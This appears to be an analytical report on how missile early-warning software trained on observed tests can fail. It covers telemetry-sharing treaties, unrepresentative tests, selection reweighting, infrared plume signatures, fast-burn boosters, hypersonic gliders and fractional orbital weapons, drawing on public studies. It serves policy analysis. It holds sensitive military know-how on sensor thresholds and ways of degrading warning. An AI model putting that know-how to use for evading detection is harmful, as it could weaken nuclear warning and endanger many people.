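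The exceptions were narrow. A state could record data on board without broadcasting them only for a re-entry vehicle, and only while hot, electrically charged air around the vehicle blocked its radio. The American Minuteman II was exempt from this time limit because it would have been expensive to redesign. A state could encrypt data from retired missile types and from no more than two flights a year of one existing type. In both cases, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated. It could never encrypt data about the stages or the device that releases the warheads.

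The exchange was close to ideal for someone modelling a plume, because the engine data were its most open part. The re-entry vehicle's broadcasts were also on the tapes, but the testing side did not have to explain their format.

### One flight a year under New START

START I expired in December 2009, and New START took effect in February 2011. The new treaty did not limit new types of missile, so it no longer needed extensive telemetry to check them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, written during the negotiations, made the case that a simpler treaty might not require exchanging telemetry, although intelligence agencies would probably prefer to continue. This is a fair argument about verification, but it leaves out the data's other use, learning what a missile would look like in an attack.

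The treaty's telemetry annex prohibits encryption only on launches whose telemetry the testing side intends to offer for exchange. On all other launches, that side may use any method of denying access to telemetry. The parties do not exchange any telemetry that originates in a re-entry vehicle. The annex requires recordings and a description of their format, but unlike START I, it does not list an acceleration profile or the factors for converting readings into physical units.

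The two sides had to exchange data on equal numbers of launches, up to five each a year. Each side chose which of its own launches to share, according to the American government's analysis of the treaty, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*. The treaty's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, set the number at only one launch per side for every year from 2011 to 2018.

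Soon after the first decision, a writer for The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, predicted that Russia would share telemetry from ageing missiles but not from its development tests of new ones. The rules allowed both Russia and the United States to do this, and it would have been in Russia's interest, but the article gave no evidence that Russia did it.

### What survives after February 2026

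The telemetry exchange ended before New START did. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid, but Russia would not meet to agree on how many launches the exchange would cover. In June, the United States said it would not hand over telemetry unilaterally, the trade publication Inside Defense reported.

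New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States did not formally respond, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Those limits concern numbers of weapons, so accepting the proposal would not have restored the exchange of telemetry. In November 2026 the presidents of Russia, the United States and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to speak of formal talks on nuclear arms control, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

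The 1988 agreement to announce launches in advance is still in use. RT, in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), reported that Russia's foreign ministry said in August that it gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis. Russian Life (2009) explained that START I also required a notice to give the frequencies on which the missile would broadcast, so other countries knew where to tune their receivers.

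China has no such agreement with the United States. When it fired a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific in July 2026, the State Department complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). A few hours may be enough to clear ships and aircraft from the impact area, but probably not to bring a radar ship across an ocean. The following month the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice in a statement that China's ambassador dismissed as political.

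The expiry of New START mattered less for test data than the headlines suggested. The big loss came in 2009, when the duty to share nearly all of it lapsed. The exchange that ended in 2023 covered about one flight a year, chosen by the side that flew it.

### Unrepresentative tests without deceit

Even a state that isn't trying to deceive anyone tests its missiles differently from how it would use them in war. A full-range flight from North Korea, for example, would pass over other countries or come down far out in the ocean, so every intercontinental missile it tested between 2017 and 2024 flew on a lofted trajectory, almost straight up. In November 2017 its Hwasong-15 climbed to about 4,475 kilometres and landed 950 kilometres away.

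Outsiders can still work out roughly how far such a missile could go. Let R be the Earth's radius, g the acceleration of gravity at the surface and h the greatest height. Ignoring the air, the Earth's rotation and the height at which the engine stops, a vertical shot needs a speed v given by

v² = 2gRh/(R + h)

The most economical path to a target at an angle θ around the Earth needs

v² = 2gR·sin(θ/2)/(1 + sin(θ/2))

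The first formula gives a speed of about 7.2 kilometres per second for a height of 4,475 kilometres, and the second gives about the same speed for a target 10,000 kilometres away. On the path to that target, however, the missile would rise to only about 1,300 kilometres. A lofted test therefore reveals the missile's energy and shows its real engine burning, but the missile climbs where an attacking one would lean over towards its target. The re-entry is also steeper and shorter. Software trained on such tests could learn a relationship between height and ground distance that does not hold in an attack.

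Fixed test ranges also narrow the data. SALT II named two American ranges, in California and Florida, and two Soviet ones, at Tyura-Tam and Plesetsk. A real attack would come largely from operational silos, mobile launchers and submarines elsewhere.

Tests are also usually single launches. The largest known exception came in August 1991, when the Soviet submarine Novomoskovsk fired 16 missiles within about four minutes. SALT II required each side to announce any test with two or more intercontinental missiles in the air at once, even if they stayed over its own territory. Single launches provide good data on one plume but almost none on how software separates dozens of plumes rising close together.

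The payload may also differ between tests and deployment. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that the United States deploys each Minuteman III with one warhead but has sometimes tested it with several unarmed re-entry vehicles. A foreign analyst who relied on those tests alone would expect more objects than the deployed missile carries. Testing with a lighter payload changes the boost phase. Suppose the last stage weighs 1,500 kilograms when empty and carries a 1,000-kilogram payload. Halving the payload raises the acceleration just before shutdown by a quarter, although the engine and its plume are the same.

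### Concealment, deception and what is proved

Concealment is well documented because governments that encrypted telemetry hardly denied it and the treaties regulated the practice. Deception, in which a state stages or describes a test to mislead others, is much harder to prove.

The strongest evidence comes from a series of missile defence tests that the US Army carried out in the early 1980s. In 1994 GAO found from government records that the Defense Department had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The staged explosion never took place. In the first two tests the interceptor missed by too much for the deception to work, and the department dropped the plan before the successful fourth test in 1984. The plan concerned an interceptor rather than an attacking missile, but it shows that a government will consider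 faking a test result to mislead foreign observers.

North Korea said that two launches, in late February and early March 2022, tested equipment for a reconnaissance satellite. The US Defense Department announced on 10 March that both had involved a new intercontinental missile, flown short of its full range. This official assessment is strong because the department had tracked the flights, but it did not publish the data behind it.

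Two weeks later North Korea announced a successful flight of the new missile, the Hwasong-17. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the North had launched the older Hwasong-15 and shown film from another day, partly because the shadows and weather in the film did not match the time of the launch. Japan continued to treat the missile as a new type. The claim that the film came from another day is well supported, but the identity of the missile remains disputed.

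If South Korea was right, North Korea launched a Hwasong-15 and announced it as a new missile. An analyst who believed the announcement would have labelled the old missile's plume as the new one's, and a classifier trained on that entry would learn the wrong label from accurate measurements. The remedy is to label flights from sensor data and treat announcements as weak evidence, which intelligence agencies presumably do already. None of these cases shows a state designing a test specifically to mislead a learned model.

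### Selection, and what reweighting can repair

Let x be a configuration, meaning a combination of trajectory, payload and operating mode. Let p(x) be the share of wartime launches that would use it, and s(x) the probability that the state shows such a launch in a test that foreign sensors can record. The observed tests then follow

q(x) = p(x)s(x)/Σ p(x′)s(x′)

where the sum runs over all configurations. A developer who knows s(x) can undo the selection by giving each observed flight a weight of 1/s(x). That works only where s(x) is above zero.

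Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile has three configurations:

| Configuration | Wartime share, p | Chance of showing it, s | Share of observed tests, q | Share after reweighting | Software's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trajectory | 60% | 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 1% |
| Low trajectory | 30% | 0.1 | 9% | 33% | 10% |
| Hidden mode | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The software errs on 1.8% of the observed tests. Reweighting them to the true two-to-one ratio between standard and low trajectories raises the estimated error rate to 4%. The actual wartime rate is 11.6%, and most of those errors come from a mode that no outside observer has seen. More tests of the same kind would not help, because their distribution q(x) would be the same whether the hidden mode made up 1% or 50% of wartime launches, provided the other two modes kept their ratio.

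With the data alone, a developer can at most assume an upper limit ε on the hidden share. If e is the reweighted error rate, the true rate can be no higher than (1 − ε)e + ε. With e at 4% and ε at 10%, the limit is 13.6%. This limit allows for the hidden share, but the developer has to get ε from intelligence or engineering judgement.

A small s(x) can be nearly as bad as zero when there are few flights. In a sample of 11, the developer would expect one low trajectory but has about a 35% chance of seeing none. If one appears, it counts five times as much as each of the others, which also magnifies any oddity in that flight.

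In practice, nobody outside the testing state knows s(x). New START let the testing state choose which launch's telemetry to share. If the launch had been chosen by lot, each side would have known s(x) for telemetry, the probability that the data from any given flight would be shared with it.

Lofted tests do not fit the formula, because a state shows them without planning to use them in war. Their p(x) may be close to zero, so reweighting would discard them. They are still valuable because the engine is the same on a lofted trajectory as on a wartime one, and analysts can use a physical model to apply what they learn from one to the other. For the same reason, s(x) = 0 is less worrying for a combination that has never flown if each of its parts has flown in some other combination. The greater concern is parts and modes that have never appeared in any test.

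### Whether a state can trust what it has not flown

A state has a strong reason not to hide too much in tests, because it needs to know that its own weapon works. Even after ten flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a mode has never been flown, flight tests set no upper limit on its failure rate. Russia's submarine-launched Bulava failed in about half of its first dozen tests, despite its designers' long experience. The United States still test-flies the Minuteman III, even though the missile entered service in 1970 and its engineers know it very well.

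But a state does not have to test everything in flight. Engineers can fire an engine on a stand, test release mechanisms in vacuum chambers, and connect a real guidance computer to a simulated flight. The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without a nuclear test explosion since 1992, although its simulations draw on more than a thousand earlier tests. This suggests that simulation can replace tests for small changes to a proven design, but is much less reliable for a new design, because engineers do not yet know which effects the simulation leaves out.

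States also differ in how certain they need to be that their missiles will work. North Korea put intercontinental missiles into service without flying one to full range, so it could not be sure a warhead would survive the long, shallow re-entry of such a flight. It evidently decided that a missile that might work was enough to deter an attack. A state planning to destroy hundreds of silos in a first strike would need far more confidence, and would have to test more of its system where others could watch.

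The argument from realistic testing is therefore strongest for propulsion. A state has to flight-test a new engine, and infrared satellites will detect the plume. The argument is weaker for a trajectory that an operator selects in software, or for how many objects the missile releases and in what order, because engineers can check much of that on the ground. It is weaker still for decoys, which a state can leave off every test that foreign radars can observe. Hidden wartime behaviour should most impair judgements about where the missile is going and what it carries.

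## New propellants and shorter boost phases

A state can build a rocket motor that gives infrared satellites much less time to observe a missile, although it cannot hide the motor from them once the missile flies. Liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles burn for roughly four to five minutes and solid-fuelled ones for about three. Engineers have studied boosters that would burn out in less than a minute. A shorter burn changes many of the features that warning software uses to recognise a missile and provides fewer measurements.

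### What a satellite measures while the motor burns

Rocket exhaust glows most strongly at the wavelengths where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide radiate. *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), a study of whether interceptors could hit missiles while their engines are still burning, gives the most detailed public account. It places much of the plume's infrared output in two peaks, at about 2.5 to 3 and 4 to 5 micrometres.

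American warning satellites have long watched a narrow band of infrared light near 2.7 micrometres, which water vapour in the air absorbs. Geoffrey Forden, then a researcher at MIT, explained the advantage of this band in *SBIRS – Signal and Background* (2008). Sunlight reflected off low cloud crosses the damp lower air twice, while light from the plume crosses it once, so the vapour dims the background more than the plume. But a satellite watching this band misses the first few kilometres of flight. The Defense Support Program satellites could not detect a plume below about 10 kilometres, according to Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, a summary of the same study by three of its members.

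The plume's brightness changes with height. At low altitude, unburnt fuel in the exhaust burns in the surrounding air, which can push an intercontinental missile's plume above a million watts per steradian (the power sent out in a given direction) at about 30 kilometres. Higher up, there is less oxygen, and the missile is moving so fast that its exhaust comes out almost at rest relative to the air. The plume therefore dims sharply at about 50 to 70 kilometres, in a dip called the trough. Barton and colleagues thought a faint plume might fall to 3,000 watts per steradian there. As the missile climbs further, the plume regains some of its brightness.

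Forden puts the peak nearer 20 kilometres and the trough between 40 and 90, so a single brightness template would fit many rockets badly. In another post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), he identified the trough in a real SBIRS image of a satellite launch. The image also showed a bright spot that was almost certainly sunlight reflected by a tall thundercloud.

A missile's brightness drops suddenly when the first stage burns out and a smaller second stage takes over. The bright plume disappears when the last stage stops, but it can also disappear while the missile coasts between stages. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute paper on space-based interceptors, cites the handbook for a Russian satellite launcher derived from the Topol missile. The launcher's motors burn for 186 seconds in all, but it coasts for 10 to 20 seconds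 between stages, so the third stage separates 211 seconds into the flight.

Barton and colleagues estimated that a missile had to cross about ten one-kilometre pixels before a modern sensor could determine its heading to within about 7 degrees. Even an accurate heading does not identify the target, because the missile can turn later. In calculations that Kleppner and colleagues describe, a solid-fuelled missile changes its flight path by about 20 degrees after 110 seconds and keeps at least 88% of its range.

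### How propellant, cloud and viewing angle alter the record

Most solid propellants contain aluminium, which leaves the nozzle as hot oxide particles. Their radiation covers a wide range of wavelengths and fills the gap between the two peaks. Soot from kerosene has a similar effect, while hydrazine fuels give more distinct peaks. This difference could help identify the fuel, but only if the sensor compares two or more bands instead of measuring a single narrow one.

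Timing is a more accessible clue. In the models that Barton and colleagues built, a solid-fuelled missile reaches 10 kilometres after about 35 seconds and drops its first stage after 60 to 65 seconds. A liquid-fuelled missile reaches that height after about 50 seconds and drops its first stage after about 120. The thrust of solid motors also varies somewhat unpredictably, so two flights of the same solid-fuelled missile may differ more than two flights of a liquid-fuelled one.

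Thick cloud hides the launch and part of the first stage's burn from the satellite, which usually still detects the later stages and the burnout. At middle latitudes there is about a 20% chance of thick cloud at any given time, though dense cloud is rare above 7 kilometres. Thin, high cloud can look like a faint plume because it lies above most of the water vapour and reflects sunlight. It is present over north-east Asia 20 to 30% of the time in summer.

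A low viewing angle dims the plume and delays detection. Schmit (2021), in *(Rocket) Plume RGB*, a guide for users of civil weather satellites, advises care near the edge of the Earth's visible disc and warns that thick cloud or low-level moisture can obscure a low plume. A missile that flies towards or away from the satellite hardly moves in the image, so its speed and heading are hard to measure without a second satellite.

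A new launch site or an unusually cloudy season is a covariate shift, while a new motor adds a class. Barton and colleagues knew of no database of plumes from the countries that worried American planners, and they advised being cautious when extrapolating from American rockets. Governments have recorded many North Korean flights since then, but researchers outside government still rely largely on data from American rockets.

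### Burn times in service and on paper

Three recent works give burn times for current missiles. Wright's *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines a proposed network of interceptor satellites. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) focuses on North Korea, and Lair and colleagues also cover Russia and China.

| Missile | Fuel | Burn time | Status | Source |
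|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (North Korea) | Liquid | 289 s | Deployed | Lair and colleagues |
| SS-18 (Russia) | Liquid | 245–264 s | Deployed | Lair and colleagues |
| Sarmat (Russia) | Liquid | Not public | Second successful test in May 2026 | Lair and colleagues |
| US and Russian solid-fuelled missiles | Solid | About 3 min | Deployed | Wright |
| DF-31 (China) | Solid | Not public, perhaps 190 s | Deployed | Lair and colleagues |
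| Hwasong-18 (North Korea) | Solid | Under 3 min | Tested and probably deployed | Wright, American Physical Society |
| Fast-burn design | Solid | 100 s | Study only | Lair and colleagues |
| Fast-burn designs | Solid | Under 1 min | Studies only | Wright |

Several of these figures are estimates. Lair and colleagues derived the SS-18's burn time from the thrust and propellant of a satellite launcher that uses the missile's first two stages. No record of a full DF-31 burn is publicly available, so their burn time of 190 seconds is a guess based on similar missiles.

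The 2003 version of the American Physical Society study appeared before North Korea had an intercontinental missile, so it used assumed burn times of 240 seconds for a liquid-fuelled missile and 170 seconds for solid-fuelled ones, based on 1960s technology. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 turned out to burn about 20% longer than assumed. The society's 2025 report used 170 seconds for the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, the same as the old assumption. This suggests that engineers can describe a future missile class fairly well before it flies, although the Hwasong-18 figure is also an outside estimate.

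Wright, the 2025 report and Lair and colleagues all draw on the 2003 study for how soon a satellite can detect and track a missile, so their agreement is less independent than it appears. The 2003 study assumed a modern sensor and allowed 45 seconds from launch for a solid-fuelled missile and 65 seconds for a liquid-fuelled one. Lair and colleagues also tried 30 and 15 seconds, but the 15-second figure assumes a breakthrough in sensing.

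Fast-burn boosters are an old idea. Defense Department studies had found burns of under a minute feasible by 1984, according to Wright, who cites a paper Ashton Carter wrote that year for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Lair and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Garwin, who argued in 1990 that a missile would need to be only 5% heavier to burn out in 100 seconds. An earlier report to a government panel reportedly estimated that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than 20%. These are all paper estimates, some of them second-hand, and none of the three recent works names a deployed intercontinental missile that burns out in 100 seconds or less. Russia's Topol-M reportedly burns much faster than the Topol, but they don't give its burn time.

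To build faster boosters, a state would have to give up some payload and pay for a new missile. It would have little reason to do so unless it expected someone to shoot at its boosters. The American plan for space-based interceptors, announced in January 2025, gives states that reason. If Russia or China responded with faster boosters, the plan would have helped cause a distribution shift in American warning data.

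### Fifteen looks or four

Suppose a sensor scans each place once every ten seconds, as the Defense Support Program satellites did. An ordinary solid-fuelled missile burns for 180 seconds, and cloud hides the first 30, which leaves 150 seconds, or 15 scans. A fast-burning missile burns for 60 seconds and climbs out of the cloud after 15 seconds, which leaves 45 seconds, or four or five scans, depending on their timing.

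Suppose also that each missile has three stages that burn for equal times, and that the last look comes five seconds before burnout, the average for a ten-second scan. The satellite then gets six looks at the ordinary missile's last stage but only two at the fast missile's, and it needs three to estimate acceleration.

Errors in the positions themselves are a minor problem. If each is off by 300 metres, about what Barton and colleagues expected of a modern sensor, the average speed between two looks is off by

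√2 × 300 m / 10 s ≈ 42 m/s

Far more uncertainty comes from the speed the missile gains after the last look. Wright calculated that a solid-fuelled missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres would fly only 7,500 kilometres if its thrust ended five seconds early, and 5,500 if it ended 12 seconds early. Wright was studying how soon an interceptor must strike, but the figures also apply to software that wrongly assumes the motor stopped at the last look.

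For the ordinary missile, the predicted range is 2,500 kilometres too short. If the fast missile passes through the same speeds in a third of the time, it gains as much speed in five seconds as the ordinary missile gains in 15, and its predicted range falls below 5,500 kilometres. A missile launched from North Korea at the continental United States would then appear unable to reach even Alaska. On a minimum-energy trajectory, the predicted ranges correspond to burnout speeds of about 6.7 kilometres per second for the ordinary missile and less than 6.1 for the fast one, while the true speed is about 7.2.

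Good software would instead identify the missile type and use that type's stored acceleration and burn time to fill in the seconds it missed. This works if the identification is correct, but if the missile is new, the software uses another missile's acceleration and predicts the wrong impact point.

Fewer looks also make it harder to identify the missile's type. If the plume appears in n consecutive looks, the visible part of the burn lasted between 10(n − 1) and 10(n + 1) seconds. That is 140 to 160 seconds for the ordinary missile, seen in 15 looks, and 30 to 50 seconds for the fast one, seen in four, so the uncertainty rises from about ±7% to ±25%. The random error in average brightness falls with the square root of n, so it is nearly twice as large for the fast missile. Brief features can also fall between looks. The solid-fuelled missile that Barton and colleagues modelled spends about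 15 seconds in the trough, so a ten-second scan always records it there. If a faster missile crossed the trough in five seconds, the scan would miss the trough half the time.

Radar can later correct the predicted impact point if the missile comes within view. After burnout, an ordinary warhead's path depends on its position and velocity, which radar can measure regardless of the type of motor used.

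### Failure to detect

A short burn is unlikely to hide a large missile from satellites. If a booster burns the same propellant in a third of the time, its exhaust flow triples and the plume should be roughly three times as bright. CIMSS's *Thermal signature of an Antares rocket launch* shows that even a civil weather satellite can detect the heat from a first stage in several infrared bands.

A state could also try to dim the plume, but Lair and colleagues doubt that this would be worth the effort. They point to Slow Walker, a 1980s programme in which Defense Support Program satellites tracked aircraft flying on afterburner, and modern sensors are probably better. Their argument is sound for sensitivity, but Barton and colleagues expected clutter, mainly sunlit high cloud, to limit a modern sensor before electronic noise did. In one analysis they used, raising the detection threshold from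 6,000 to 8,000 watts per steradian cut the false alarm rate from one in 10,000 per pixel to one in a million, but also meant missing dimmer plumes. Jets and large fires also make bright spots, so software that detects an aircraft still has to distinguish it from a missile.

The rule for confirming a launch may be more likely to fail than the sensor. Barton and colleagues estimated that the Defense Support Program would need three looks to confirm a solid-fuelled missile and estimate its path, and five or six for a slower liquid-fuelled one. The fast missile in the example allows four looks, which is enough for a three-look rule but not a five-look rule, however bright the missile is. A rule that requires the point of light to move a certain distance would be safer, because a faster missile covers the distance sooner. No public document gives the rule that operational software uses.

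### Wrong typing

Misidentifying the missile's type is the more serious risk. In most past launches, missiles that burned longer also had longer ranges, so a classifier could learn to infer range from burn time. Judged by burn time alone, a fast-burning intercontinental missile resembles short-range missiles, many of which burn for about a minute. Its plume also ends at about the time an ordinary solid-fuelled missile drops its first stage. If the software allows for a coasting period of up to 20 seconds, it may wait for a second-stage ignition that does not happen.

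The fast-burn missile's speed would distinguish it, because at burnout it is moving several times faster than an ordinary missile at the end of its first stage. A classifier might not give speed enough weight, depending on its training examples. Developers could add simulated fast-burn missiles, and the physics is understood well enough to make that worthwhile, but they would still be guessing at the details of a motor they had not seen.

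Even telling a liquid-fuelled missile from a solid-fuelled one takes time. Wright estimates that 45 seconds after launch, very little information is available about a missile's type and eventual path. By 75 seconds, a solid-fuelled missile's first stage has burned out, which confirms the kind of propellant. A missile with a 60-second burn would already have finished burning by then.

North Korea's move from the Hwasong-15 to the Hwasong-18 is a milder change that has already happened. The burn became about 40% shorter, but the new missile behaves much like solid-fuelled missiles that satellites have observed for decades. Software trained only on earlier North Korean launches would have been poorly prepared for it. Software also trained on Russian and American solid-fuelled missiles would probably have recognised the Hwasong-18 as solid-fuelled, though it might have attributed the missile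 to the wrong country.

### Less time

Most published work on fast burns is about interception, which must happen roughly before the missile burns out. The 2025 American Physical Society report puts the latest useful intercept at about 260 seconds after launch for the Hwasong-15 and 145 seconds for the Hwasong-18, if the aim is to protect the whole continental United States. Subtracting the time needed to detect and track each missile leaves 195 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 100 for the Hwasong-18. A space-based defence would need at least 400 interceptors to stop one Hwasong-15 and 1,600 to stop one Hwasong-18. A missile that burned out in under a minute would leave almost no time to intercept it.

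Warning continues after burnout. Wright gives a flight time of about 35 minutes for a 10,000-kilometre missile, so a burn two minutes shorter would shorten the flight by at most about 6%. The figures for required interceptors therefore don't show whether a president would receive a warning in time. The interception studies are still relevant to warning for their plume physics, the height at which satellites first detect a missile, and the number of seconds needed to establish its heading.

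The interception studies also discuss decision time, the extra seconds a crew might spend working out whether a detection is an intercontinental missile, another type or a spoof. Warning crews face the same questions. They can keep working on them after the motor burns out, but they get no more infrared data on it, so a shorter burn leaves them with less. The National Academies' *U.S. Boost-Phase Defense* notes that even for existing missiles, the interval between detection and the end of the boost phase is often as little as a minute.

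Newer sensors recover much of the lost information. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the scanning sensor on SBIRS revisits a place twice as often as the Defense Support Program did, with three times the sensitivity. If that means once every five seconds, it would observe the fast missile in the example nine times. A sensor that looked once a second would observe it 45 times, the last within a second of burnout. Scaling Wright's figures as before gives a range error of less than 2,000 kilometres for the once-a-second sensor, even if the software made the same crude assumption.

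The step-starer on SBIRS helps only where operators or software have pointed it. Barton and colleagues warned that a steerable high-resolution telescope could not follow launches from widely separated places at once. A single test from a known site would therefore get the best coverage, while some missiles in a large attack might be covered only by the scanner. The 2025 report suggests that machine learning and better sensors could speed up trajectory estimates, but calls the possible gains "as-yet-unquantified".

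## Hypersonic gliders and fractional orbital bombardment

A ballistic warhead's position and velocity at burnout determine the rest of its path, including where it lands. For a missile flying 10,000 kilometres on a minimum-energy path, an error of one metre per second in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 6 kilometres. A few good measurements are therefore enough to show which region is under attack.

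A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle to the edge of space, and the vehicle then glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere. A fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS, puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes one revolution. Both need a large rocket, so infrared satellites detect the launch as they would a ballistic missile's, but the launch gives much less information about the target.

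### From rocket to glide

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulates a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. A three-stage rocket derived from the Peacekeeper, a retired American intercontinental missile, carries the glider above the atmosphere. The glider coasts, re-enters and pulls out of its dive at about 7 kilometres per second. It starts to glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at a height of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres per second. At the end of the glide, it rolls upside down and dives at the target.

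To stay level, a glider of mass m needs a lift L given by

L/m = g − v²/r

where v is its speed, r its distance from the Earth's centre and g the acceleration of gravity. At 6 kilometres per second the last term is about 5.6 metres per second squared, so the air has to supply only about 4. As drag slows the glider, it needs more lift, which it can get only from denser air, so it sinks. In the model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres.

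By a rough calculation, software that assumed a ballistic path would predict an impact less than 4,000 kilometres from the launch site, a few hundred kilometres beyond the point where the glider pulls up. The real target could be more than 10,000 kilometres away. At burnout, a glider launched from East Asia at the United States might therefore look like a missile about to fall into the Pacific.

A glider's unusually flat boost helps identify it, but a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which is low and fast, makes a similar though gentler turn. For software trained on ballistic launches, this overlap is concept shift. Correctly identifying the rocket is not enough either, since the same rocket can carry a warhead or a glider.

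A glider turns by rolling, which points part of its lift sideways. If it rolls by 45 degrees and holds its height, the sideways acceleration equals the vertical lift, about 4 metres per second squared at 6 kilometres per second. Ignoring drag, that moves it 7 kilometres off its old course in one minute, 180 in five and 720 in ten. Whenever sensors lose the glider, the area where it could be grows quickly, and so does the area it could hit. Continuous tracking narrows the possibilities, because the glider can reach fewer targets as it slows and every turn shortens its range.

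### How brightly a glider shines

A glider is much easier to see in the infrared than a warhead in space, because air heats the glider to well over 1,000 kelvin, while a coasting warhead is usually below 300. Tracy and Wright calculated a glider's infrared brightness and compared it with two detection thresholds. They used 20 kilowatts per steradian for the Defense Support Program, an estimate based on its detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and 6 kilowatts per steradian for a sensor like those on SBIRS, a figure from the study by Barton and colleagues. The glider stayed above the higher threshold for the first 19 minutes of its glide, in which it covered about three quarters of its maximum range, and above the lower one almost to the end.

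The aerospace engineers Candler and Leyva disputed Tracy and Wright's brightness estimate in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (2022), which simulated the airflow around the same shape in detail. They calculated that Tracy and Wright's temperatures implied a nose-up angle of 5.5 degrees. At that angle the vehicle's lift would be only 0.4 times its drag, instead of the assumed 2.6, and it could not stay in level flight. The heating formula was also based on only two Space Shuttle cases and overstated the temperature. At the correct angle the glider would fly higher, in thinner air, and be dimmer still.

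| Brightness from above at 6 km/s (kW/sr) | 2.69–2.95 micrometres | 1.4–3.0 micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | 370 |
| Candler and Leyva, corrected angle | 4.9 | 29 |
| Candler and Leyva, corrected angle and height | 2.95 | 22.1 |
| Assumed detection threshold | 20 (Defense Support Program) | 6 (SBIRS-like sensor) |

Candler and Leyva have the better argument, because the glider that Tracy and Wright modeled could not have stayed aloft. Tracy and Wright had checked their method against another team's simulation and matched it to within about 8% in two longer-wavelength bands, but that match does not correct the problem with the vehicle. Both sides agree that a sensor like those on SBIRS could detect the glider. They disagreed about whether the Defense Support Program's satellites could, and the last of those have since retired.

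Tracy and Wright's glider is about 60 times brighter than the detection threshold of a SBIRS-like sensor, while Candler and Leyva's is less than four times brighter and dims as it slows. The threshold assumes that the sensor looks at the same place once a second, which suits the step-starer better than the scanner. Software or an operator would therefore have to keep the sensor pointed at a moving glider.

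Tracy and Wright calculated that once the glider they modelled had dimmed below the threshold, it could turn at most 200 kilometres to the side and fly 400 kilometres further. A dimmer glider would drop out of sight earlier, at a higher speed, and could then reach a larger area. Flying more slowly would make a glider dimmer, but Wright and Tracy found in a later paper that it probably has to stay fast to evade defences.

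American officials are less optimistic about existing satellites. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) gives the difficulty of detecting, identifying and tracking hypersonic weapons as one reason for building new satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* cites the similar view that the heat signature diminishes after the boost phase. These claims are compatible with the modelling, because the software can lose a glider among sunlit clouds even when the glider is bright enough for the sensor. Neither side of the debate in the journal tested its estimate against satellite measurements of a glider in flight.

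### The Soviet orbital weapon

In the early 1960s, American warning radars faced north, towards the shortest path from the Soviet Union. In March 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of "global missiles" that could come from other directions and make the warning system unimportant, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Three design bureaus competed to build one. The winning design, the R-36-O, was a two-stage rocket that carried a warhead, a guidance unit and a braking engine into orbit.

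*Two Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Kawame, 2024) compares the Soviet weapon with China's. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of the missiles from 1968 but did not fit them with nuclear warheads until 1972. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* dates the first operational unit to August 1969. In 1968, after watching many of the tests, the CIA still could not tell whether the weapon was an orbital system, an intercontinental missile on a depressed trajectory, or both.

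The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system was a poor weapon in other respects. Its braking engine and guidance unit left only about a third of the orbital payload for the warhead. American analysts expected it to miss by typically 2.4 to 4.8 kilometres, compared with about 800 metres for the ordinary R-36. The United States also built over-the-horizon radars and launched infrared warning satellites. Submarines gave the Soviet Union another way to attack from unexpected directions. Under SALT II, Moscow agreed to dismantle 12 of the system's launchers and convert the other six. It gave up the system in the early 1980s.

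Kawame concludes that the United States could easily have detected such an attack. It probably could have detected the launch easily, but recognising the rocket as a weapon would have been harder.

### A satellite until it brakes

Staying in orbit at a height of 150 kilometres takes a speed of 7.8 kilometres per second, only about 8% more than an intercontinental missile reaches on a 10,000-kilometre flight. At orbital speed, software that projects the path forward from burnout finds an orbit that misses the ground and therefore no impact point, just as it correctly would for a satellite launch.

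The Encyclopedia Astronautica lists several Soviet tests of fractional orbital bombardment under Cosmos satellite names, with research on the upper atmosphere and outer space as their stated purpose. They flew from Baikonur, where the Soviet Union also launched satellites, so a classifier could have mistaken them for satellite launches. This is another case of concept shift. Such mistakes become easier as the number of satellite launches rises.

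Braking reveals a fractional orbital weapon. If its engine slows it by one kilometre per second, a large reduction, at an altitude of 150 kilometres, it travels about 2,500 kilometres further and reaches the ground in about six minutes. With a smaller reduction in speed, it has to start braking earlier, which gives the defender more time.

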